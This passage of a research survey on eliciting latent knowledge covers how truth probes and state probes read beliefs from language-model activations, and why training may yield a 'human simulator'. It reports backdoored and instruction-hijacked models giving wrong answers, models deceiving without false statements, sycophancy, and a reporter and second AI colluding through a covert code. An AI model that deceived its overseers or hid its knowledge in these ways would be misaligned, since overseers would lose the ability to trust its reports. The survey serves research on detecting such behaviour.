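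In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models played poker, a word game with a secret impostor, and repeated games against an opponent with an unknown strategy. For four of the five hidden facts, linear probes were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled games and the models had to answer without that training. But a linear predictor trained on the raw game information stayed near chance on two facts that required more than counting the opponent's moves, so the probes were not doing all the inference themselves.

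The evidence that the models acted on these beliefs is weaker. In the repeated games, pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's play closer to the expected play in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For one model playing poker, the result was about what chance would give. Sobotka and colleagues define a model's belief as the most accurate information a linear probe can extract, and they acknowledge that this need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. This distinction matters for ELK because a probe trained on the true cards might pick up evidence that the model holds but has never used to form a view about the cards.

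These games include facts that the overseer cannot compute from the record. The simulator that dealt the cards or chose the opponent supplies the true labels. The experiments compare the probe's output with these labels and with the model's answers, but not with what a person watching would have concluded. They therefore don't show whether the probe's output would match the model's view or the person's when the two disagree.

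### What the toy settings do establish

ELK by probing requires that networks represent the state of the world without being taught to, and in a form that a probe can read. The Othello network could have failed to meet either condition. If a network that almost never makes an illegal move had turned out to have no board state that a probe could read, there would be little point in probing a larger network for a diamond.

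The argument about belief states also gives a reason to expect the SmartVault predictor to track the diamond. In the version where the thief's fake screen later rips, a predictor that had lost track of the diamond would mispredict the footage after the rip, just as a network that merged "1, 0" with "1, 0, 1" would make a wrong prediction one token later. This reason does not apply if the theft never affects anything the camera records. Representing the diamond's location would then not improve the network's predictions, so even a perfect probe might find no such representation.

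## Choosing what to decode: a whole state or the truth of single statements

Unlike an Othello board, a scene described in words doesn't come with a complete list of variables, so researchers have to choose what to look for. State-level decoding reads out the values of many variables, such as where every object is, without needing a statement to judge. A truth probe takes the activations for one statement, such as "The diamond is on the pedestal", and classifies that statement as true or false.

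### Reading a state from a story

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, published the year before Othello-GPT, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) decoded simple states from BART and T5, two language models trained on ordinary text. They first trained each model further on text about one of two small worlds. In Alchemy, the text lists the liquid in each beaker and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix. In TextWorld, a text adventure, a player opens chests and picks up keys.

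Their probe checks each fact in a fixed list of possible facts. It runs a sentence such as "the second beaker has 2 green" through the same language model and averages the activations. A linear classifier then compares this average with the average activation for the words in the story that mention the second beaker, to judge whether the fact is true. In TextWorld, the probe can also label a fact "unknown", because the player may not have found out yet whether a key fits a door.

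| | Alchemy: entities right | Alchemy: whole states right | TextWorld: entities right | TextWorld: whole states right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

An entity here is a beaker, an object or a pair of objects, and it counts as right only if the probe gets every fact about it right. If a probe reads each entity in a seven-entity state correctly 75.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right only 14% of the time. In Alchemy, the probe was also only 13 percentage points more accurate per beaker than guessing that nothing had changed.

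Li, Nye and Andreas then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two stories that began with the same beakers, but emptied the first beaker in one story and the second beaker in the other. They took the activations from the first story and replaced the part for the second beaker with the matching part from the other story, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. The edit raised the share of T5's next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty from 37.9% to 75.4%.

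### Joining "Greg" to "nurse"

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) applied state-level decoding to Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The model has 40 layers and 5,120 activations per token. The probes read out a state and, despite the name "propositional probes", are not given a statement to judge.

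Each test passage describes two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food, so there are six facts to recover. Training a separate probe for every possible fact would be impractical, since 60 names and 60 occupations already make 3,600 pairs. Feng and colleagues instead identify the names and attributes separately, then work out which belong together.

The first step uses four linear probes at layer 20, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The occupation probe has a direction for each occupation. The direction for "nurse" is the average of the activations for "nurse" minus the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and outputs the occupation with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold.

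Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", these probes find two names and two occupations but not who does which job. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had suggested where to look. The activations for each word are roughly the sum of a part for its meaning and a part, called a binding vector, that marks which other words it goes with:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b₁ and Z(nurse) = f(nurse) + b′₁

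The binding vectors for Greg and nurse need not be equal, but they should match in some way that the vectors for Greg and physicist do not.

To find the directions that carry this match, the researchers erase it and look for ways to restore it. They take a passage about two people and move both people's binding vectors to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the attributes. The model can then only guess who has which attribute, so it gives the right answer half the time. Next they nudge the activations for one name by x and those for its attribute by y, with opposite nudges for the other pair, and measure the probability of a correct answer, F(x, y). It rises only if x and y match. The matrix of second derivatives

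H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

records which pairs of directions restore the link. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, are enough. When the researchers swapped two names' activations along those directions, the model swapped their attributes too. This worked even for a third person, although H came from passages about two.

The binding score for two tokens is a dot product along these directions, with the stronger ones weighted more heavily. Here it is with invented numbers and two directions in place of 50, after weighting:

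| | Greg (1.0, 0.2) | Laura (0.1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.9, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| physicist (0.2, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Each attribute goes to the name with the higher score, so the readout is that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist.

### When the model gives wrong answers

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on passages built from simple English templates. They then tested them on short stories that another model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probes with asking Tulu about each fact, first under normal conditions and then in situations that make it answer wrongly. In one, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the passage. In another, they trained a backdoor into Tulu that made it answer questions about Spanish passages incorrectly.

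The overlap score in the table is the number of facts in both the decoded set and the true set, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each set has six facts and they share five, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Passages | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes | All six right, asking | All six right, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
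| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, "opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 | 7% | 98% |
| Stories, "opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, "opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish, backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

The injected instruction ruined the model's answers but had almost no effect on the facts the probes decoded. With the backdoor, the probes still recovered most of the facts, but they decoded a whole passage correctly only 9% of the time.

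For the third situation, gender bias, the researchers wrote passages that gave two people's genders and occupations, sometimes against the stereotype, and used the binding score to link each occupation to "male" or "female". Both the model's answers and the binding scores were less accurate when the passage went against the stereotype, but the binding scores' accuracy fell much less. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model links the words and how it answers. Even a readout that accurately reports these links will therefore repeat any errors in them.

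All six facts are written in the passage, so an overseer who can read it doesn't need a probe. The Spanish backdoor comes closest to the ELK problem. An overseer who reads only English would see confident wrong answers, while probes trained on English recover most of the facts in the passage. But the passages are very simple and describe nothing that changes. Even so, the binding scores were too noisy to clearly distinguish the second person in a passage from the third.

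### When there is no board to read

Most scenes worth monitoring change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. The text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

If the model keeps something like a board, its activations at that last word should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, one for each object in their vocabulary, to predict which box held the object, if any. They trained another 100 to predict only whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence. On CodeLlama-13B, counting only objects mentioned in the text, the probes for the whole state stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer, where chance is about 12%. The probes for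 the one box reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, so its activations at the last word don't encode the whole state either.

The state might instead have been stored earlier in the text, so the researchers also probed the box number in each instruction for that box's contents at that point. On Llama-3.1-70B, these probes found 51% of the objects that were there, but only 15% of the objects they reported were really in the box. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the information they need at the end, once the text makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a representation of the boxes as they read.

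These shortcuts can cause errors. When an instruction removes an object, the models seem to attach a "removed" tag to the object itself, whichever box the instruction named. If so, when the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should wrongly omit the hat from the contents of Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49%.

This finding is not conclusive. The probes were linear, and in the Othello work linear probes did badly when the labels divided the information in the wrong way. The models also did the task poorly in this format, which had no worked examples. Llama-3.1-70B gave a box's exact contents 26% to 56% of the time, depending on how many changes the box had gone through, compared with 57% to 91% after two worked examples. A model that tracked the boxes better might represent more of them. However, the confirmed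 prediction about the hat supports the explanation independently of the probes.

The contrast with Othello makes sense because Othello-GPT needs nearly the whole board to predict a move on every turn, while the word after "Box 1 contains the" depends only on Box 1. BART and T5 also differ from Llama because the part of the network that Li, Nye and Andreas probed lets every word draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The words that describe a beaker at the start can therefore carry its final contents. Llama processes the words that first place an object in a box before it reaches the instruction that removes that object.

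Probing a language model may therefore recover only the information needed to work out the state, such as which objects the text mentioned and which it removed, rather than a complete state like a board position. One way around this is to add a question to the text and probe the activations at that point, ignoring the model's own answer. But someone then has to think of the question, and the main attraction of decoding a whole state was avoiding that.

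### Training a truth probe

A truth probe starts from a statement. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote thousands of simple, clearly true or false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran the statements through Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the full stop, where the model seems to store information about the whole sentence. They then built a probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, the same difference-in-means method as in the SmartVault example.

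The usual alternative, logistic regression, looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. That can make it a better classifier but a worse guide to what the model uses. Suppose t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, f is some unrelated feature such as the topic, and the two activations are

x = (t + f, f)

The weights (1, −1) separate the groups perfectly because (t + f) − f = t. But if a researcher adds (1, −1) to the activations for a false statement, t rises by 2 and f falls by 1, so the edit also changes the topic. If f has the same average in both groups, difference-in-means gives (2, 0), and adding that raises t by 2 without changing f.

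Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then used the probes to edit a 13-billion-parameter model while it judged statements about Spanish words. A score of 100% means the edited model is as confident that false statements are true as it normally is about true ones, or the reverse. Edits using the difference-in-means probe scored 85% for making false statements look true and 97% for making true ones look false. Edits using the logistic regression probe scored 33% and 52%, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

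### Why "not" breaks a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier probes, one trained on labelled statements and one that searches for truth without labels. Both failed "to generalize in very basic ways". The model was LLaMA 30B, according to their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. A probe trained on labelled statements without the word "not" did not generalize to statements containing it. They also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

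Marks and Tegmark suggest an explanation. Besides truth, t, a model may represent how closely the things in a sentence are associated, a. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". In this illustration both features take the values +1 and −1:

| Statement | t | a | Probe trained without "not" (2t + 2a) | Probe trained on both kinds (2t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
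| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Poland | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Poland | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

The first probe perfectly separates true from false on the statements it was trained on but cannot do so on the other two. A probe trained only on the negated statements would have the weights (2, −2), which are perpendicular to (2, 2). In one of the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false city statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction that did so for their negations. The two directions lined up in later layers.

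Training on both kinds helped, mainly on other negated statements. Transfer also improved with model size. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

A truth probe might instead track how likely the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely text from unlikely text. It separated true from false Spanish statements well, because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in that set (0.95). It did worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be unlikely, such as negated statements. So the models represent something about truth beyond likelihood.

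However, edits along the "likely text" direction also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts on the Spanish statements, scoring 70% and 54%. A successful edit on statements that are both true and likely is therefore weak evidence about whether the direction represents truth or likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also accept that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". This is a serious gap for ELK, because a probe for common belief would behave like a human simulator.

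### How far truth probes generalise

Later tests have had mixed results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews earlier research in which probes trained on a single dataset lose about 25% of their accuracy on new kinds of data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets carry over well to new tasks. It also cites evidence that when a model is told to deceive, probes follow the answer it was told to give rather than the truth. The paper proposes that models have many truth directions at once, from fully general ones to ones that work in a single domain, which would explain some of the disagreement in the earlier research.

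*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth directions on logical variations of statements and on question answering. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), transfer was strong for the logical variations but weaker for exam and trivia questions. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, probes generalised significantly worse when tasks required just a few more steps of computation. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask about the consequences of a long plan, which a model can rarely just recall.

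Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they held them. Both activation probes did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

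Some failures come from judging one statement at a time. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false. Even a perfect truth probe would miss this deception if it judged only the model's sentences, because each one is true. A state readout could still reveal the fact the model left out. A probe with only two classes also has to call every statement true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

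### One theft, decoded both ways

Suppose a thief switches off the guard's radio, swaps the diamond for a glass copy and leaves by the loading bay without closing the door. The overseer sees something sparkling on the pedestal and wants to know whether the diamond is still there.

A researcher has built a state readout for two objects, the places they could be, and whether each door is open. If the model represents the scene and the readout works, it gives:

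| Variable | Decoded value |
|---|---|
| Diamond | Thief's pack |
| Glass copy | Pedestal |
| Front door | Shut |
| Loading-bay door | Open |

The overseer learns about the open door without asking. "Radio" is not in the readout's vocabulary, so the readout contains nothing about the radio and looks the same as it would if the radio were working normally. If the model behaves like the ones Tang and colleagues studied, it may also not work out where each thing is until the text makes that relevant.

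The overseer can use a truth probe to ask about the radio, but has to think of the radio first. The next table gives invented scores for a probe that tracks only truth (t) and for one that also tracks how expected a statement sounds (a). A positive score means "true".

| Statement | t | a | Truth only (t) | Truth and expectation (t + a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | −1 | +1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
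| The glass copy is on the pedestal | +1 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| The guard's radio is off | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The second probe is wrong about both objects, but the overseer can tell it is faulty without knowing where the diamond is. The statement "The diamond is not on the pedestal" is true and still associates the diamond with the pedestal, so it scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The probe has now classified both a statement and its negation as true, so one of the classifications must be wrong.

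This check would not catch a human simulator, because the simulator would consistently label the first statement true and its negation false. A state readout with the same fault would also be consistent, showing the diamond on the pedestal and no glass copy in the vault.

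## Labelling the training cases: why correct labels may not be enough

A probe learns from labelled cases, and outside games and simulations, people usually provide the labels. If people make systematic mistakes, a human simulator will fit their labels better than a direct reporter. If they make no mistakes, both will fit equally well, so the labels won't determine which one training produces.

### Two reporters and 1,000 labels

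Suppose people watch 1,000 nights at the SmartVault and label each one "in the vault" or "gone". The predictor has the diamond's location right every night. People may make no errors, or they may make 20. Those 20 errors might all come from a mirror trick that fools everyone, or from people pressing the wrong button at random.

| People's errors | Labels the direct reporter misses | Labels the human simulator misses |
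|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 20, all from the mirror trick | 20 | 0 |
| 20 random slips | 20 | 20 |

The mirror trick favours the human simulator, as the false record did in the Othello example. Random labelling mistakes count equally against both reporters, because neither can predict them.

A few patterned errors need not be decisive. Suppose training minimises

(share of labels missed) + λ × (penalty)

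where the penalty depends on how the reporter works, such as how complex it is, and λ sets how much that matters. If the penalties are P_D for the direct reporter and P_H for the human simulator, the direct reporter still wins in the second row when

λ(P_H − P_D) > 20/1,000 = 0.02

Christiano and colleagues think that finding a penalty that favours the direct reporter is a more fundamental difficulty than labelling errors, but they also suggest several ways to deal with the errors. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, or find the few cases that most influence the reporter and relabel them more carefully. These methods don't help in the first row, where the labels contain no errors.

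### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem for each problem. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Two special nodes represent the AI's answer, D, and the reward in training, U. A variable is observable to the AI if it has an arrow into D, and latent otherwise. The developers have their own observable variables, and U can depend only on those.

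In their main example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers ask it whether the sun was shining, Y. The reports contain no measurement of sunshine, so the developers cannot reward the AI for matching Y. They can only reward it for matching an evaluator's best guess, E:

U = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The developers want honest answers, but an honest answer can be false. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest mistake because the evidence was misleading. A referee who wrongly believes that perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes will also make honest mistakes, but because of a bad model of the world.

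Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. Let o be everything the AI observes, Pr the true probabilities and Pr_A the AI's own. If o always settles the question, so that Pr(Y = y | o) = 1 for some value y, then above some level of capability

argmax_y Pr_A(Y = y | o) = the true value of Y

where "argmax" picks out the most probable value. The proof shows that the gap between Pr_A and Pr shrinks as the AI's performance approaches the best possible. Once the gap is below one half, the true value has more than half of the AI's probability. The condition on o is demanding, and linesmen who are right 99% of the time do not meet it.

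If the evaluator were always right, developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training, meaning that in some training situation

argmax_y Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | o)

Every agent that performs optimally in training is then dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to any kind of evaluator. The mirror trick meets this condition, but the random slips do not, because a person's most likely verdict is still the true one. The theorem only covers agents that earn the maximum reward, so a real training run that stopped at 98% agreement with the labels could still produce the direct reporter.

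Theorem 5.2 covers the first row of the table. Suppose the evaluator's best guess is right throughout the set S of training situations but wrong in some situation outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator. This is because a reward for giving the most probable truth and a reward for matching E favour the same behaviour on S and different behaviour elsewhere, so training on S cannot distinguish between them.

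Both results assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so nobody has to work out which coordinates count as "in the vault". These assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so they probably don't weaken the impossibility result, but the hopeful result in Theorem 4.1 depends on them. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward.

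Debate about Theorem 5.2 should focus mostly on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may produce either one. The theorem therefore establishes only that training *may* produce the simulator, and gives no probability. It would not apply to developers with good reason to think that their method favours honest agents.

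### Whether the theorems reach probes

Friedl and colleagues limit the impossibility result to strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour. A probe reads activations, but this doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity, because researchers usually train the probe by comparing its answers with labels, and the same ambiguity remains even when every label is correct.

A linear probe, however, is too simple to compute what a person would conclude from the footage. It can act as a human simulator only if the model already represents that conclusion, or something that closely tracks it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If the diamond's location is easy to extract this way and the person's conclusion is not, the probe should learn to report the location.

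A linear probe cannot build its own model of people, which is an advantage over the reporters that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. Their human simulator could either build its own model or reuse the predictor's. They concentrated on simulators that build their own, partly because preventing reuse would not stop a reporter from doing so. A linear probe could still reuse the predictor's model.

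The second may be quite likely. A language model needs to represent what people believe to predict what they write, and there is evidence that linear probes can read the beliefs a model attributes to others. The SmartVault predictor may not even need a model of people. In simple scenes, a person thinks the diamond is safe whenever the footage shows a diamond, and the predictor has to represent the footage to output it. A probe for "the footage shows a diamond" would match every training label but would be wrong when a picture of the diamond is in front of the lens.

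When both facts are readable, the result depends on how strongly the model represents each one. Let s be +1 if the diamond is in place and −1 if it is gone, let h be the same for what a person would conclude, and suppose the activations are

a = s·u + h·v

where u and v are two directions. In the training cases s = h, so the average activations are u + v for "in place" and −(u + v) for "gone". Difference-in-means gives the weights w = 2(u + v) and a cut-off of zero. When the diamond is gone and the person is fooled, s = −1 and h = +1, and the score is

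w · a = 2(u + v) · (v − u) = 2(|v|² − |u|²)

The probe gives the person's answer if v is longer than u, and the true answer if u is longer. For example, with u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1), the score is −6 and the probe correctly reports that the diamond is gone. With v = (0, 3), the score is 10 and it reports that the diamond is in place. Both probes classify every training case correctly and differ only on disagreement cases, so experiments on transfer from easy cases to hard ones matter.

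A weak probe can also be too weak to find the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a 2022 competition for ELK proposals, describes a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language. A fact's position in the list may depend on what else the predictor recorded and in what order. A linear probe, whose weights are fixed, could not reliably find information about the diamond in such a list, but the predicted footage might still be easy to read. The probe would then be more likely than a flexible reporter to end up as a human simulator.

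Theorem 5.2 therefore does not rule out honest probes, but using a simple probe does not guarantee an honest one. If developers do not know whether the truth or the person's conclusion is easier to read, they are still in much the position the theorem describes.

### Harder training cases

Christiano and colleagues looked for remedies by proposing training strategies and trying to imagine a situation in which each would fail. They rejected a strategy if they found one plausible failure. Their counterexamples show that a method can't be relied on in the worst case, but not that it would usually fail.

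"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers improving the training data by having a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's judgment will not match the operator's label.

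Their counterexample is a reporter that reasons as a perfectly thorough person would, checking all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels but fails when an attack relies on physics that no person understands. A linear probe could not do all that checking, so this remedy may work better for probes than for the reporters they considered. If a probe matches the operator's labels on cases that fool observers, it is not just copying the observers. But it could still fail on attacks that no person understands if the model represents what a well-informed person would conclude and the probe reads that representation.

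AI assistants could help people understand more and so label still harder cases. However, training may give the predictor knowledge that would take far more computation to explain to anyone. A reporter could then simulate people who are as well informed as the assistants could make them, and miss any tampering those people would miss.

A more speculative version searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best predictive model might have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still be unable to label whether the diamond was there.

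### Penalties on how the reporter works

If better data cannot separate the direct reporter from the human simulator, a penalty on complexity might. A description of the direct reporter only has to include how to find the diamond in the predictor's variables, while a description of the human simulator has to include a person's whole way of reasoning, so the penalty should favour the direct reporter.

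Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. In their version, people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They think in terms of moving objects, while the predictor tracks individual cells. A direct reporter has to specify the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The rules people use to describe how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator is simpler.

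A penalty on computation has a better chance of favouring the direct reporter. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct reporter can reuse that result, while the human simulator has to infer the location from the footage. But if the training scenes are easy for a person to interpret, simulating the person takes a fixed amount of computation. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the direct reporter might have to consult so many of them that it needs more computation than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a well-chosen set of difficult scenes could preserve the direct reporter's advantage.

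Another proposal is to penalise reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late. In the version where the fake screen later rips, the predictor works out that the thief has taken the diamond before it works out whether a person will ever notice. A direct reporter can therefore rely on earlier variables than a reporter that predicts what a person will believe. But a thief might first rig the camera to show a diamond permanently, and only then decide whether to steal the real one. In that case the predictor can work out what a person will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone, so the penalty favours the reporter that predicts the person's belief.

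A linear probe on an early layer resembles a reporter trained under all these penalties, since it has few weights, does little computation and cannot use later layers. The counterexamples therefore suggest that such a probe might fail when the truth is spread over many activations in a complicated way, or when the model represents how things appear before it represents how they are.

### Checking answers against each other

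A human simulator can give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so requiring opposite answers does not catch the simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler check that looks for strange patterns across many cases.

Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Some action plans repeatedly access one location in memory. People can see this but consider it harmless. The predictor has learned that it often corrupts the camera. For these plans, it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. People would expect such footage only 2% of the time, and would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for it.

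A human simulator sees all this safe-looking footage and divides it between the two explanations that people recognise:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reporter | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

The human simulator almost never reports both a successful defence and tampering, because either explanation makes the other unnecessary. Nothing about the vault explains why a successful defence should prevent tampering. An overseer could notice this pattern without knowing what happened on any particular night.

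A more sophisticated reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious pattern disappeared. This would require information about where people's expectations go wrong. Running the full predictor many times would take a lot of compute, but a model only twice the size of the human one might be good enough and need far less. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still give the direct reporter a large advantage. A linear probe cannot make such adjustments by itself, so the check may be more useful for probes, though it needs a probe for each of the two facts and enough cases to reveal the correlation.

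### Proposals from the ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its competition and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. One idea that earned an honourable mention was to reward reporters whose answers vary when the predictor's internal state changes but the camera footage does not. A human simulator's answers would not vary in this way, because they depend only on what a person can see.

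But the reward would encourage any kind of variation. A reporter could use the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the footage. A linear probe could get some of the reward by giving weight to an irrelevant fact outside the camera's view, such as whether it is raining.

Several prize-winning proposals would reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. But the reporter and the second AI could develop a code, in which answers about things people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the moon, carry information without being true.

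Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Each theft hardly differs from the last, but the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "gone" to "in the vault". However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for example, inserting "not" changes its activations only slightly but greatly changes what they represent.

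Abram Demski's winning proposal is the closest to the Othello experiments. It makes the smallest edit to the predictor that changes the reporter's answer to one question, recomputes everything that depends on the edit, and has a person judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A complex reporter could pass this test without reporting the truth, by detecting edits to one part of the predictor and using them to select which set of answers to give. A linear probe with fixed weights is too simple to do this. But editing a representation of what a person believes could also produce a coherent set of answers, so passing the test would not prove that a probe reads the truth.

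### Describing a better overseer

More recently, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to keep the imperfect feedback but add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, indicating how good the feedback is. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The researchers hope the model will learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and then answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

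One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, labelled each example with its slant, and then tested the model with the label "unbiased". In the other, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Training sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, and the model was tested at 0%. Controls had no labels or randomly shuffled ones.

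| Training | Even-handed political answers | False positives on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No evaluator labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive means telling a user that a wrong answer is right. The labels clearly helped, but in the political experiment they recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness that the slanted training had removed. A Claude model graded those answers, and a closely related one had written the training examples, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as showing only the direction of the effect. In the arithmetic experiment, six of the nine runs learned to use the label, and the other three stayed sycophantic.

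The arithmetic experiment is also an easier test of extrapolation than it may seem. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, with s between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. Rejecting the wrong answer already earned more points in half of that range, where s was below 1. At a suggestibility of 0%, the model only had to keep doing what it had learned to do for the stricter evaluators in training.

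The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its prize results, with labels that numbered a series of increasingly careful overseers. It objected that the simplest thing for a model to learn is how the real training data depends on the label. If no real overseer ever had the number used at deployment, the model might treat the number as an accident or behave unpredictably. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model may discount an implausible description of its evaluator. They argue that describing the flaws in feedback is still easier than giving flawless feedback, and that the method can be useful without solving the whole problem. Their experiments use no probes and measure what the models write. The experiments involve slants and sums that people can check, so they do not test whether a model would reveal something its overseers could not see.

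## Testing a probe where the gap is planted

Only cases where truth and appearance differ can show whether training has produced a direct reporter or a human simulator, and an overseer has no correct answers to check against there. Experimenters can build such cases themselves, so that they know the truth. They withhold it while training the probe, then use it to score the probe.

### A diamond in a Python list

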